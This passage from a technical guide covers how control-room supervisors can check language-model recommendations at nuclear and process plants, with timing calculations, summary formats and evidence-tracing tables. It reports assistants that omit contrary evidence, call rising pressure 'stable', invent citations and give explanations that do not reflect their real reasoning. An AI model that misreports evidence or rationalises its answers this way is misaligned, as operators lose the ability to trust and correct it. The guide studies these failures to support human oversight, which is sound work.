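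The rule allows operators to start a safety system early or step in if one fails. But ONR expects the design to prevent them from disabling or weakening a system that is working correctly while the plant still needs it. If an assistant recommends disabling or weakening such a system in the first half hour, the supervisor should refuse, however good the summary looks. ONR decides case by case on older plants that rely on earlier operator action, and the rule does not cover severe accidents beyond those the plant was designed for.

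The American counterpart, the standard ANSI/ANS-58.8, sets the times that designers must allow before they may "credit" an operator's action (assume in the safety analysis that someone will do it). ANSI's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984) used those times to decide whether an action could be left to people or had to be automatic. The margins are deliberately generous. According to the 1994 edition, which the NRC quotes in its guidance on fires, operators were expected to be faster in practice. The current edition, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), also covers how plants validate and track these times.

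The NRC considered its own time rule from 1978. *Item B-17* reports that the staff assumed, without measurements, that trained operators would fail about once in 100 actions in the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later on, compared with once in 10,000 for automatic controls. The agency closed the matter in 2000 without a new requirement, citing better training and symptom-based procedures.

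These rules matter to a plant that adds an assistant, because compulsory checks slow credited actions. The NRC reviews the human factors of a control-room modification that affects the timing of operators' tasks or their workload and could be significant for safety. A plant would be wise to redo the time calculation before it buys the software.

Process plants usually work out the available time separately for each alarm. In a review called alarm rationalisation, engineers record what the alarm means, what the operator should do, what happens if nobody does it and how long the operator has. Suppose the level in a tank rises by 2 per cent a minute, the alarm sounds at 80 per cent and the automatic shutdown starts at 90 per cent. The board operator has 5 minutes before the shutdown. If closing a valve and waiting for the level to respond takes 2 minutes, the remaining 3 are enough to read a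 one-minute summary and spend 75 seconds checking one claim.

The engineers who chose that alarm limit probably assumed the operator would know what to do without first having to check a piece of software. Setting the alarm at 70 per cent would add 5 minutes, but it would also sound for upsets that would have corrected themselves, and crews already get too many alarms. Forecasts can also add time, and the Honeywell pilot in Texas gave an average of 12 minutes' warning before the alarm. That would be very useful if the forecasts are reliable, but the operator has to judge a problem that the instruments barely show yet. Some process incidents are slower, and one formaldehyde-plant scenario used in simulator experiments runs for 18 minutes.

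### Why average times mislead

A margin of 6 per cent is too small if the 16 minutes is what a typical crew needs. Chang (2024), in *IDHEAS Suite for Human Reliability Analysis*, reports that crew times generally fit a lognormal distribution, in which most crews are near the middle and a few take far longer. The spread is widest for control-room actions that take less than about 20 minutes. In one set of experiments, a crew slower than 95 per cent of the others could take six times as long as the median crew. For long actions, Chang thinks a factor of two is a reasonable limit.

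Xiao and colleagues assume a much narrower spread in their software, with a slow crew taking about 1.6 times as long as the median crew. Even so, if the median crew in the invented incident needs 16 minutes, about 41 per cent of crews would need more than the 17 available. For 95 per cent of crews to finish in time, the time available would have to exceed the median crew's time by about 60 per cent. If a slow crew takes twice the median time, that margin rises to 100 per cent, and if it takes six times the median, to 500 per cent.

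The factor of six may be too pessimistic for the NRC's purposes, because the data include crews that made a mistake, such as starting the wrong procedure, and then corrected it. The NRC counts such mistakes separately. But a supervisor who is misled by an assistant and recovers has still lost that time, so a plant testing an assistant should probably keep those runs in its data.

The NRC advises collecting a range of times, especially when the time required is close to the time available. In its valve example, the quickest response takes 15 to 20 minutes, but all 65 crews finish within 35 minutes, so the analyst should use 35.

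A crew can also finish its checks on time but do them badly. In a later method, IDHEAS-ECA, the NRC calculates the chance of running out of time at a normal pace separately from the chance of making a mistake, and counts time pressure as a cause of mistakes. If each chance is 5 per cent, the chance of failure is nearly 10 per cent. A crew that hurries through its checks is less likely to run out of time but more likely to make a mistake.

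Interruptions are easy to leave out of an estimate. ONR wants the calculation to include time for operators to finish what they are doing, make sense of the situation and deal with the alarms. It also recommends testing whether a foreseeable delay would turn success into failure. In the invented incident the spare time is 1 minute, so one phone call from a field operator could be enough to cause failure.

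Several recommendations at once leave less time to check each one. A second recommendation with eight claims would add 11 minutes of reading and checking, bringing the total to 27 minutes before anyone carries out the second action. ONR's 30-minute period does not restart when new information arrives. A supervisor with two recommendations should normally start with the one that has the earlier deadline, and so needs to know both deadlines.

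The assistant may also change its advice while the supervisor is checking it. Suppose it issues a new version after the eighth check, with three claims altered. Reading the new summary and checking those three claims takes another 4 minutes 45 seconds, and the crew is too late. Designers could reduce this problem by freezing the text during a check and marking what has changed. A frozen recommendation can go out of date, so the display would also need to warn the supervisor if new readings no longer support the action. It is best to check slow-changing facts first, such as whether a pump is out for repair, and to leave pressures and levels until shortly before acting.

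### What to do when the checks don't fit

Even the version with eight claims leaves the crew too little time to replace a wrong recommendation, a flaw that the time margin doesn't show. The supervisor finishes the last check at minute 14, with 6 minutes left for a 5-minute action. If that check shows that the recommendation is wrong, the crew has 1 minute to find a better one.

The calculation should therefore include the time needed to reject the recommendation and do something else. Suppose the crew could diagnose the fault from the written procedure in 4 minutes and then act in another 5. To leave time for this, the crew has to stop checking at minute 11, which allows five checks instead of eight. If those checks haven't settled the question, the crew should drop the recommendation and follow the procedure.

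Following the procedure without the assistant is the most natural fallback at a nuclear plant, where the plant has validated its emergency procedures and crews practise them on simulators. It is a weaker fallback at a process plant with sparse procedures for upsets. Operators also need to have kept in practice, and it helps if one of them has followed the procedure from the start, so that the crew doesn't begin at step one with 9 minutes left.

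A safe holding action is often better still, because it gives the crew more time. It might mean stopping a planned power increase or reducing the feed to a process unit. If a 1-minute action extended the window in the invented example from 20 minutes to 40, the crew could check all twelve claims with a margin of 68 per cent. At a nuclear plant that meets the 30-minute rule, letting the automatic systems work may also provide that extra time.

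Holding actions such as reducing the feed lose production, and a full shutdown also stresses equipment and brings risks of its own. Some holding actions also fail to stabilize the plant. For example, a runaway reaction can continue after operators cut the feed. The plant's engineers should choose holding actions in advance for each type of event and calculate how much time each one gains. If the assistant proposes one during the incident, operators have to check that recommendation too.

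When neither option is available, the supervisor has to choose which claims to check, based on whether the crew would act differently if a claim were false. Suppose the assistant reports a burst tube in steam generator B and recommends isolating it. The crew would act differently if the radiation were in the steam line from generator A, or if A were not available to cool the reactor. It would do the same thing whether the reactor shut down at 10:42 or 10:44. The supervisor should therefore check the two claims about the generators first, and if either is false, there is no need to check the rest.

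The assistant shouldn't rank the facts to check itself, because if it has misdiagnosed the fault, its ranking will probably be wrong too. Engineers and operators can instead agree on a short list of facts for each kind of action. For isolating a steam generator, the list might include which generator is leaking and whether another can take over.

One check is also worth keeping for an instrument the assistant did not cite, because the assistant may have left out a reading that contradicts its diagnosis.

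The harder an action is to undo, the less a supervisor should rely on a partial check. Two or three good checks may be enough for a small change in feed that the operator can reverse within a minute, but they are not enough for stopping emergency cooling.

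## Writing summaries a supervisor can absorb

In the invented incident above, the supervisor had one minute to read the assistant's summary. A badly written summary takes longer than that to read, or misleads a supervisor who reads it quickly. Alarms caused much the same trouble in control rooms long before language models were used there.

### 275 alarms in 11 minutes

On the morning of 24 July 1994, an electrical storm upset several units at the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Staff shut down most of the affected plant but kept running the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a case summary from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, describes the next five hours. Pumps kept sending flammable liquid into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, although the control system showed it as open.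 The vessel filled, and the liquid escaped through the pressure relief system into the flare line, which could not handle it. A pipe broke and released about 20 tonnes of liquid and vapour, which exploded after reaching an ignition source about 110 metres away.

According to HSE's information sheet on alarm handling, the two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. In its case summary, HSE also criticises the control-room screens for giving no overview of the process. The lack of an overview probably did as much harm as the alarms, because an overview could have shown liquid entering the vessel and none leaving, whatever the valve signal indicated.

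Process plants now judge their alarm systems mainly against two documents. EEMUA 191 is a guide from a British association of equipment users, now in its fourth edition as EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024). ISA-18.2 is an American standard that ISA, the society behind it, last updated in 2016. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) sets out limits from both, using the editions then in force:

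| Measure, for each operator | Limit |
|---|---|
| Average alarms in 10 minutes, normal running | About 1 (both documents) |
| Most alarms in any 10 minutes, during an upset | 10 (ISA-18.2) or 20 (EEMUA 191) |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% (ISA-18.2) |

An alarm flood starts at more than ten alarms in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five. Sources differ on EEMUA's alarm limit for upsets. *EEMUA 191 implications of revision 3 on KPIs* uses a target of 10, and the operators at Milford Haven received 25 times that many alarms.

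The average of one alarm every ten minutes reflects how long it takes to deal with an alarm properly. The IChemE Safety Centre expects an operator to need about ten minutes to assess the situation, correct it and see the process respond.

Better alarm priorities would have helped at Milford Haven, but maybe not enough. The same guidance suggests giving high priority to about 5 per cent of alarms. Five per cent of the 275 alarms is about 14, which is still a flood in 11 minutes. A crew in that position needs someone or something to work out what the 14 have in common.

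### How a summary saves work

During an alarm flood, an operator has to read each alarm, decide which ones belong together, look for a common cause and estimate how much time is left to act. A good summary does some of this in advance. If a pump stops and sets off 60 alarms, one line about the pump can replace all of them, provided the crew can still open the full list.

Computer operations staff have a similar problem. *AlertGuardian* (2026) describes software for large cloud systems, where more than a dozen critical alerts can remain after filtering. A language model turns these into a short account of the cause and the remedy that lists at most five alerts. The developers chose a faster model over one that reasons at length because engineers need the answer during the fault.

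A summary can also include calculations that operators would otherwise do in their heads. *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (Alhazmi, 2026) describes such a summary for a simulated chemical plant. For each safety limit, it gives the distance to the limit, the trend, the time left at the present rate and a projection of what happens if nobody acts. A language model received the summary and adjusted the plant without human approval, so the results don't show how well people would do with it.

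They do show that a small omission can matter a lot. When the plant received a new target for product grade, the summary listed the target next to the measured value. Once the software also reported the difference between them, the model tracked the new grade in all three test scenarios. The model could have done that subtraction itself, and so could a tired operator, but it seems unwise to rely on the operator to do it.

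### How a summary makes more work

A summary takes time to read and space on the screen. Most adults read ordinary prose at about 240 words a minute, so a 120-word summary takes about half a minute. At the Milford Haven alarm rate, 12 more alarms would arrive in that time. At Novovoronezh, the summary would also have to share one display with the procedure, because trends and alarms fill the others.

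After reading a summary, the supervisor has to match the prose to the instruments. Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ATIM*, measured how long such matching takes. Students and experienced operators read a procedure step, then checked the corresponding value on a simulated nuclear display. The researchers fitted equations that predict the time from the number of items on the screen, the similarity of their names and the distance the mouse travels.

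The operators' equations give about 5.5 seconds for an average easy step, where the right value was one of about four items on the screen, and about 12 seconds for an average hard step, where it was one of about 13. At those rates, eight claims would take about 44 to 96 seconds. That is quick, but the participants had no other task, and the data leave out failed attempts. The predictions for individual steps were also off by about 3 seconds on average.

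In these equations, moving the mouse accounts for most of the extra time on hard steps. The crowded screens also had the longest distances, so the fit may not separate the effects of crowding and distance very well. Still, a summary line that opens the right instrument display when selected would probably save the supervisor more time than better wording.

Frequent rewrites also make summaries harder to absorb. A language model can describe an unchanged fact in new words each time, so "pressure is falling slowly" becomes "pressure continues to decline". The supervisor then has to work out whether the plant has changed or only the wording. If the software rewrites a 120-word summary every 30 seconds, reading every version takes up all of the supervisor's time.

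This gets worse when several agents report at once. If one agent reports on alarms, another on the diagnosis and a third on the procedure, the supervisor has to reconcile three texts. Two of them may seem to disagree only because one used readings from 10:46 and the other from 10:48. If all three agree, they may have relied on the same faulty sensor, which is another case of common-cause failure. A single summary with one data time is better, provided it shows any real disagreement between the agents.

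Finally, too much detail can hide the one reading that matters. If nine lines report normal values, a reader in a hurry will probably skim the tenth. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* requires every alarm to be useful and relevant to the operator and to have a defined response. The same test works well for a summary, so a line that could not change what the supervisor does next should be one click away rather than in the summary itself.

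### How a short summary misleads

Cutting lines from a summary can also be dangerous. A reading that doesn't fit the diagnosis is easy to cut as a stray detail, but it may be the only sign that the diagnosis is wrong. At Milford Haven, a summary based on the control system's signals would have listed the vessel's outlet valve as open. At Three Mile Island, a summary that matched the crew's view of events would have left out the hot pipe downstream of the relief valve.

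When a summary leaves out evidence against its diagnosis, the omission is hard to catch because every sentence may be true. The supervisor can check all of them, find no mistake and still approve the wrong action. The design therefore has to reserve a place for that evidence.

### Choosing a form

A length limit keeps a summary from overloading the reader, and both *AlertGuardian* and Alhazmi's summary have one. The plant should decide in advance what to cut first when the text is too long, and contrary evidence should never be cut. The display should also show how much it has left out, for example "14 more alarms".

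The best order is less clear. *ARGUS* (2026), an assistant for engineers who maintain cloud software, puts the severity, a plain explanation and the cause above the detailed evidence, so an engineer who reads only the first few lines still gets the main point. But people who see the answer first tend to read the evidence as support for it. Operators also need different information at different times. *Alarm Information in Fault Diagnosis* divides alarm handling into six stages (observe, accept, analyse, investigate, correct and monitor) and finds that the information needed at one stage may conflict with that needed at another.

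When a supervisor has to accept or reject a recommendation, it makes sense for the summary to start with the decision and its deadline. The evidence against the diagnosis should come straight after the diagnosis, before the evidence for it. Operators can reduce the influence of the assistant's answer by forming their own view before they open the summary, as Hildebrandt suggests.

With fixed fields, operators learn where to look, and they can notice an empty field more easily than a missing sentence. Engineers can also test a fixed format much more thoroughly than free prose. *Automating Cause-Effect Specification with Knowledge Graphs and Large Language Models* (2026) gives some support for this approach. A small language model received only a structured record of each fault and the required action, and turned it into a sentence or two for operators. A qualitative check found no invented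 equipment or faults. However, these texts were plant documentation, and the model did not have to interpret a live incident.

A fixed format should probably keep one line open for free prose, which is better for describing events nobody foresaw. That line needs plain wording too. *Alarm Information in Fault Diagnosis* criticises an alarm that reads "Oxygen in flue high/low", because high and low oxygen need different responses and the message reports an effect but not its cause.

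A control-room summary shouldn't display "94% confident" unless someone has checked how often answers with that rating are right. An early version of *ARGUS* displayed the language model's own estimate of its confidence, but the estimate varied between runs of the same scenario. The developers replaced it with a label that ordinary software calculates from the record of the investigation.

Numbers can update continuously if the words around them don't change. Rewriting the text interrupts the reader, so the assistant should do it only when the likely cause, the recommended action, the deadline or the evidence against the diagnosis has changed. The display should mark only those changes, because marks on every line are useless. If the assistant withdraws a claim, the claim should stay visible for a while, crossed out, because someone may already have acted on it.

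Showing rival diagnoses gives the supervisor more to read, but two or three are enough, and Alhazmi's hardest scenario is a good argument for including them. The same language model handled the same simulated upset twice, at two settings for how much reasoning it does. At the lower setting it diagnosed a sticking valve and the plant shut down, while at the higher setting it identified an imbalance in the raw materials and kept the plant running. This was a single pair of runs, but a supervisor who saw only the first diagnosis would have had no indication of the second.

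The last choice is when the assistant should stay silent. Lim and colleagues' testbed waits for a typed question, such as whether it is safe to raise the power. That avoids interruptions, but the operator has to know what to ask. An assistant that reports only important changes avoids this problem, but its silence could mean that nothing is wrong, that the data feed has failed or that the software has crashed. A small status line with the time of the last data and the words "no diagnosis" would let the crew distinguish these cases.

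### A Korean design for the diagnosis screen

Cho and Lee (2026) work through many of these choices in detail in *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants*. Their design shows a machine diagnosis to nuclear operators and doesn't use a language model. They start by asking what can go wrong at each stage of an operator's reasoning. For example, an operator may misjudge how much time is left, so the screen shows the time until the reactor shuts down automatically.

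The design always shows plant state, alarms, the leading diagnosis and the entry conditions for the matching procedure. It shows trends and each variable's contribution to the diagnosis when the operator asks for them.

When the software detects an abnormal state, a button lights up on the operator's normal display. Pressing it opens one screen with two navigation bars and five areas that show the diagnosis, the time to automatic shutdown, a plant diagram coloured by how much each system contributed to the diagnosis, a table that marks each entry condition true or false, and details of whatever the operator selects. Because everything is on one screen, the operator can go from a diagnosis to the readings behind it without searching through menus.

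The true/false table is the best part of the design because people will see any "false" entry, which is evidence against the diagnosis.

Other parts of Cho and Lee's screen are weaker. They argue for offering several candidate diagnoses rather than one, but the screen puts one diagnosis in a yellow panel and shows its rivals only after the operator selects it, so a busy operator will often see only that one. The coloured diagram shows which systems led the software to its answer, but not the evidence against it. Warnings about faulty sensors appear only when the software has found a fault, so an empty space could mean either that the sensors are sound or that the check missed something.

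Cho and Lee expect the layout to reduce mental effort and improve situation awareness, but they report no test with operators. They plan to connect the layout to a plant simulator and measure situation awareness, response time and diagnostic accuracy.

### Adjusting the output to the operator's workload

A crew can absorb more at some moments than at others, so another idea is to have the software estimate the operator's workload and adapt to it. NuHF-Claw, Xiao and colleagues' agent for estimating the risk of operator error, attempts this. It first matches the written procedure to the plant's screens and works out the clicks each step needs. It then runs those clicks through ACT-R, a computer model of how people see, remember and move, to predict how long the operator will take and where they may get confused. Next, a language model uses the NRC's IDHEAS-ECA method to estimate the probability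 of a mistake in the operator's thinking.

A final "safety gate" combines these estimates into one risk figure and compares it with preset limits. At low risk, the software may help with small tasks such as finding the right screen. At high risk, it may only suggest actions, with an explanation of the risk, and the operator has to approve them.

This limits what the software can do, but it doesn't necessarily limit how much the operator has to read. A suggestion, an explanation and a request for approval all add work for an operator who is already overloaded. As workload rose, a gate designed to protect attention would cut the summary down to the decision, the deadline and the contrary evidence. It would also have to be faster, because the error estimate can take 150 seconds, and more than 60 alarms would have arrived at Milford Haven in that time.

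The workload estimates could still help with assigning checks. In a simulated electrical fault, the software gave one operator the maximum score of 100 for both mental demand and time pressure, and gave two colleagues 20 for time pressure. If those estimates are right, one of the two colleagues should check the recommendation.

In a very small test, three graduate students in nuclear science carried out shutdown procedures on a full-scale simulator for 20 to 40 minutes each, with a reward for speed. (The paper later mentions six participants.) The researchers compared the predicted times and workload with mouse records and questionnaires, and reported close agreement. This tests the predictions, but not whether the gate helps anyone. Trials with working control-room crews have not yet been done.

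*A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2026) similarly aims to estimate situation awareness in real time. In the model, training quality and stress are the main causes of declining situation awareness. Better-worded summaries can't make up for poor training, and can probably help only a little with stress.

Most of the evidence from human participants concerns related questions, such as how long operators take to match a written step to a screen, or whether prioritising alarms helps, as the formaldehyde-plant experiments tested. None of these studies gave operators two versions of the same incident summary and measured which they understood better. A plant could run that comparison fairly cheaply on its own training simulator.

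### An eight-line summary, rewritten

Here is an invented summary from a reactor with two steam generators, A and B:

1. The reactor shut down automatically at 10:42 after a significant loss of coolant pressure.
2. Pressure has continued to decline, but more slowly.
3. Emergency injection is operating as designed.
4. Elevated radiation in the steam system is consistent with a burst steam generator tube.
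5. Steam generator B is the most likely source.
6. Conditions in the reactor building remain broadly stable.
7. Other parameters give no immediate cause for concern.
8. Recommend prompt isolation of steam generator B (confidence 94%).

It reads well but is almost impossible to check. No line names an instrument, only the first gives a time, and "prompt" doesn't set a deadline. Line 7 is too vague to interpret. Line 6 is the worst, because the model describes the pressure in the reactor building as "broadly stable" when it has been rising slowly for six minutes. Rising pressure there points to a leak inside the building, not to a burst tube.

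The same incident could look like this, with invented instrument numbers:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Isolate steam generator B? Needed by 11:02, before B fills with water |
| Likely cause | Burst tube in B |
| Evidence against | Reactor building pressure 4 kPa above normal and rising (PT-301, 10:51). A burst tube alone should not cause this |
| Evidence for | Radiation in steam line B 40 times normal (RM-12, 10:51). Line A normal (RM-11, 10:51) |
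| Other cause | Pipe leak inside the building, with or without a burst tube. Check water level in building sump (LT-410) |
| Effect of action | A must cool the reactor alone. A has feedwater and normal level (FT-21, LT-21, 10:51) |
| Missing | Radiation in water drained from B. Sampling line closed since 10:43 |
| Changed since 10:48 | Evidence against is new |

The new version is about 50% longer than the old one, but the supervisor can use it faster. The first three rows alone show that the recommendation isn't ready for approval, and the fifth identifies the reading to look at next. The new version omits the automatic shutdown and the emergency injection because the crew confirms both as part of its procedure. It also omits the confidence figure.

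The language model shouldn't fill in the "evidence against" row, because it may well write "none", for the same reason it called the building stable. Engineers can list in advance what the instruments should show for each common diagnosis, and ordinary software can compare that list with the readings and print every mismatch. For a burst tube, the list would include normal pressure in the reactor building. These lists cover only the faults the engineers thought of, so the crew still needs the full alarm list within reach.

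## Tracing a recommendation back to plant evidence

In the rewritten summary above, every reading has an instrument number and a time, so the supervisor can look it up. This is only the first step in verification, because a reading that matches the display may still come from a faulty sensor, and even a correct reading can lead to a false conclusion.

### The links of the chain

An evidence chain can have five kinds of link, and each goes wrong in its own way.

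| Link | What can be wrong | Check that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw reading, with the instrument's tag (its unique label) and the time | The sensor has failed or drifted, the value has frozen, or the tag belongs to the other steam generator | Compare it with another instrument, ideally one that measures something different |
| Derived value, such as a leak rate calculated from readings | Wrong formula or units, inputs from different times, one bad input | Open the inputs and redo the calculation |
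| Retrieved document, with its revision number | A later revision has replaced it, it covers another unit, or the passage doesn't exist | Read the passage in the copy that the plant keeps up to date |
| Inference from the evidence to a cause | Another cause would produce the same readings | Find a reading that would differ under the other cause |
| Recommendation | The cause is right but the action is wrong, for instance because a pump is out for repair | Check the procedure's conditions and cautions, and the state of the equipment |

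A mistake early in the chain makes everything that depends on it unreliable, so two claims count as one piece of evidence if both come from the same instrument. The shared instrument is easy to miss with derived values, because a leak rate in litres a minute doesn't look like a radiation reading, even if the software calculated it from one.

A language model can report every reading correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion, so checking only the numbers is quick but can miss the error. On the Texas A&M test rig, GPT-4o copied the readings correctly but diagnosed a heating problem, when the rig was cold because it was idle.

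### Four questions about the evidence

A supervisor has to check separately whether the evidence for a claim exists, whether it is current, whether it supports the claim, and whether the assistant left out any contrary evidence.

Language models sometimes cite sources that don't exist. Lybeck, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Role of Uncertainty Quantification in the Explainability of Large Language Models*, asked an assistant at Idaho National Laboratory for the top five publications on micro reactors. One of the books it listed doesn't appear to exist, and it named the wrong editor for another. The titles are also about small chemical reactors, not nuclear ones, so even the real books wouldn't have helped a nuclear engineer. Ordinary software can catch an invented tag or document by looking it up in the plant's index, but it can't as easily detect that a real book is about the wrong kind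 of reactor.

Software can also compare timestamps and revision numbers, but engineers have to decide when information is too old to use. A pressure reading from two minutes ago may be useless after a pipe break, while this morning's list of pumps under repair is probably fine if nobody has changed it since.

The supervisor needs plant knowledge to judge whether the evidence supports the claim, because that depends on what the instrument measures and what else could change its reading. To find out what the assistant left out, the supervisor has to look beyond the evidence it cited.

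### A true signal, misread

The panel light at Three Mile Island would have passed the first two of those checks, because it existed and was up to date. The plant had installed it after the same relief valve stuck open a year earlier. But the presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the light showed only that the valve had been commanded to close. It was a mistake to infer from the light that the valve had closed.

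The best evidence against that inference was the temperature of the drain pipe below the valve. According to one emergency procedure, 200°F (93°C) indicated an open valve. The shift supervisor remembered a reading of around 230°F, and the recorded temperature reached 285°F (141°C). The crew thought the pipe was hot because one of the valves usually leaked slightly, and because this valve had just opened as designed and the pipe would need time to cool.

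Both explanations were reasonable in the first few minutes. Watching the temperature trend could test them, because the pipe would cool if no steam was entering it but stay hot if the valve above it was open. More evidence came about ten minutes into the accident, when an alarm signalled high water in the sump at the bottom of the reactor building. The pressure and temperature in the building were also rising.

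The crew misread a second accurate signal in much the same way. The water level was high in the pressuriser, the tank that controls the reactor's pressure. The operators took this to mean that the whole system was full, but steam bubbles were forming in the reactor and pushing water up into the tank. The falling pressure should have made them doubt that the system was full, but they had learned in training to fear overfilling it.

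The valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes, until someone closed a backup valve in the same line. The pressure then began to rise. Closing the backup valve early on would have been a simple, easily reversed test of the crew's belief. Some of the best checks are small actions like this, provided the plant has approved them beforehand.

An assistant that receives only the signal telling a valve to close can't determine the valve's position. If that signal is labeled "valve closed", nothing in the assistant's data shows that the valve might still be open. Engineers should therefore label each signal by what it represents, for example "close command sent". Although the work is tedious, they need to do this for every valve and pump the assistant may mention.

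### A leaking tube, claim by claim

In this invented case, a reactor is running at full power. At 14:10 the assistant reports that a tube in steam generator B is leaking 15 litres a minute. It recommends shutting down the reactor within six hours, then isolating steam generator B. The instrument numbers and limits are also invented.

| Claim | Assistant's source | Independent instrument or record | Result |
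|---|---|---|---|
| Radioactive water is reaching the steam system | Monitor on the condenser exhaust (RM-21, 14:08) | Laboratory sample of the exhaust | Agrees |
| The leak is in B | Monitor on steam line B (RM-12, 14:08), three times normal | Laboratory samples of the water in A and B | Only B is radioactive |
| The leak is 15 litres a minute | Calculated from RM-21 and yesterday's coolant sample | Flow into the reactor system (FT-31) minus flow out (FT-32) | 320 − 280 = 40 litres a minute |
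| The plant has six hours to shut down | Procedure AP-12, revision 7 | The plant's current copy | Revision 8 allows one hour if the leak exceeds 30 litres a minute |
| B's steam relief valve is shut | Close command (14:02) | Switch on the valve stem (ZS-14) and temperature in the vent pipe (TT-15) | Shut, and the pipe is cold |

The evidence supports the diagnosis but not the deadline. The assistant calculated the leak rate by dividing the radioactivity escaping each minute by the radioactivity in a litre of coolant. With 3,000 units escaping and 200 units in a litre, that gives 15 litres a minute. But the 200 came from yesterday's sample. If a litre now holds only 75 units, the leak rate is 40 litres a minute.

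Alternatively, the tube may really be leaking 15 litres a minute while a pipe inside the reactor building leaks the other 25. The level in the building sump would help to distinguish these explanations, and an operator can read it in seconds, much faster than getting a fresh coolant sample. Until the crew knows, it should plan for the larger figure and the one-hour limit.

The flow comparison is a good check because flow meters share little with radiation monitors. A second radiation monitor might have the same calibration error or power supply as the first, and would then be a poor defence against common-cause failure. However, the comparison works only while the coolant's temperature and the water levels are steady, because water shrinks as it cools.

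A crew with an hour can check all five claims. After a burst tube it might have time for only two.

### Why the model's own reasons are not evidence

A supervisor can also ask a language model why it reached a diagnosis, and it will usually give a clear answer. Researchers call such an explanation plausible if it sounds right and faithful if it reflects what actually produced the diagnosis. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) explains that a plausible explanation can be unfaithful because the model computes it separately, after giving the answer, and nothing guarantees that this computation uses whatever produced the answer. The model may instead construct a likely story. Reading more explanations doesn't show whether they are faithful, because a model can rely on a factor and never mention it.

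In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) tested some of the reasons models give for rejecting an option. Small open models chose between several options, each with a short profile, then named one they had rejected and a fact they claimed was missing from its profile. In about 32 per cent of the cases where a model named a specific gap, the profile contained the fact. The control-room equivalent would be an assistant that dismisses a pipe leak, citing a missing pressure reading from the reactor building, when the reading is in its data.

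Where the fact really was missing, Rastogi added a sentence that supplied it and asked again. In one group of three models, this moved the choice towards the rejected option more than an irrelevant sentence did (odds ratio 3.6), but three other models showed no clear effect. Even an irrelevant sentence moved the choice more when Rastogi added it to the option the model had rejected by name than to one it hadn't mentioned. So the stated reasons seem to affect the choice sometimes, but a user can't tell when.

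Results for larger models are more encouraging. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They gave 18 models questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, then changed one or two details of the patient. Five other models had to predict the new answer, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

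Gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 75 per cent of the time without the explanation and 80 per cent with it, errors fall by 5 of 25 percentage points, a gain of 20 per cent. Across the 18 models, gains ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. A model's own explanations also helped more than those another model wrote for the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that a model's explanations draw on some information about how it reaches its answers.

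But between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the new answer wrong. The rate was 7.7 per cent for GPT-5.2, 6.4 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 7.8 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car go straight and explained that it would avoid active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

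Newer models may do better, although Mayne and colleagues found no clear improvement with size among the commercial models. None of their questions concerned a plant, and the observers were models rather than operators. Researchers also have no agreed way to measure faithfulness. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), they have to use indirect tests, whose conclusions can vary with the task and the model.

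Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, recommend treating such explanations as arguments for a person to evaluate rather than as accounts of how the model reasoned. This suits a control room because the supervisor can check an argument against plant evidence. If the assistant argues that radiation in steam line B points to a leaking tube, the supervisor can check the radiation and the inference without knowing how the model produced the argument.

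The model's hidden reason for a diagnosis still matters to whoever decides how far to trust the assistant next time. Suppose the model picked generator B because B had tube repairs last year, and added the radiation reading to its explanation afterwards. The diagnosis may be right today, but the same reasoning would lead it to pick B when A is leaking.

### What a confidence figure is worth

There is very little evidence on whether language models can detect their own errors on nuclear questions. Lybeck and colleagues asked their laboratory's GPT-4o-based assistant three questions, each worded in three ways. The idea is that answers deserve less trust if they change with the wording.

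In one question, the researchers asked for the stiffness of Inconel 690, a metal alloy used in reactors. The assistant gave 211, 207 and 208 gigapascals. All three are reasonable at room temperature, but the stiffness falls to about 125 gigapascals at 2,000°F (1,093°C), and none of the answers mentioned temperature. When the researchers asked what mattered most in determining the figure, the assistant correctly named temperature. It had left out relevant knowledge, and the consistency of its three answers did not reveal the omission.

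A question about how stress affects the time operators take was harder to judge. All three answers described stress slowing operators down. Lybeck and colleagues point out that some kinds of acute stress make people faster but more prone to errors, so the answers agreed but were incomplete.

The answers were also scored for similarity by comparing their words. This can mislead badly because "The story is about a dog" and "The story is not about a dog" get a very high score despite their opposite meanings. In a control room, "valve B is open" and "valve B is not open" would have the same problem.

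Asking the model how sure it is doesn't solve this. The assistant reported being "highly confident" about what trash racks do (they keep debris out of a plant's water intake), and it was right. But Lybeck and colleagues warn that a model can be confidently wrong. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) tested models' reports about their own state, such as "I'm uncertain", and found that they shifted with the wording of the task even when nothing relevant had changed.

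These examples illustrate the problem but do not measure it. To estimate how often answers rated, for example, "94% confident" are correct, a plant would need about 90 answers with that rating, all on incidents with known causes, and the estimate would still be accurate only to within roughly 5 percentage points. The result would apply only to the model and the kinds of incident tested, so the plant would have to repeat the test after a software update.

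### PRO-AID: diagnosis by equations, explanation by language model

Argonne's PRO-AID avoids many of these problems because the language model doesn't make the diagnosis. *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems* (Dave, Nguyen and Vilim, 2024) describes a test of the design on a liquid sodium loop at Argonne.

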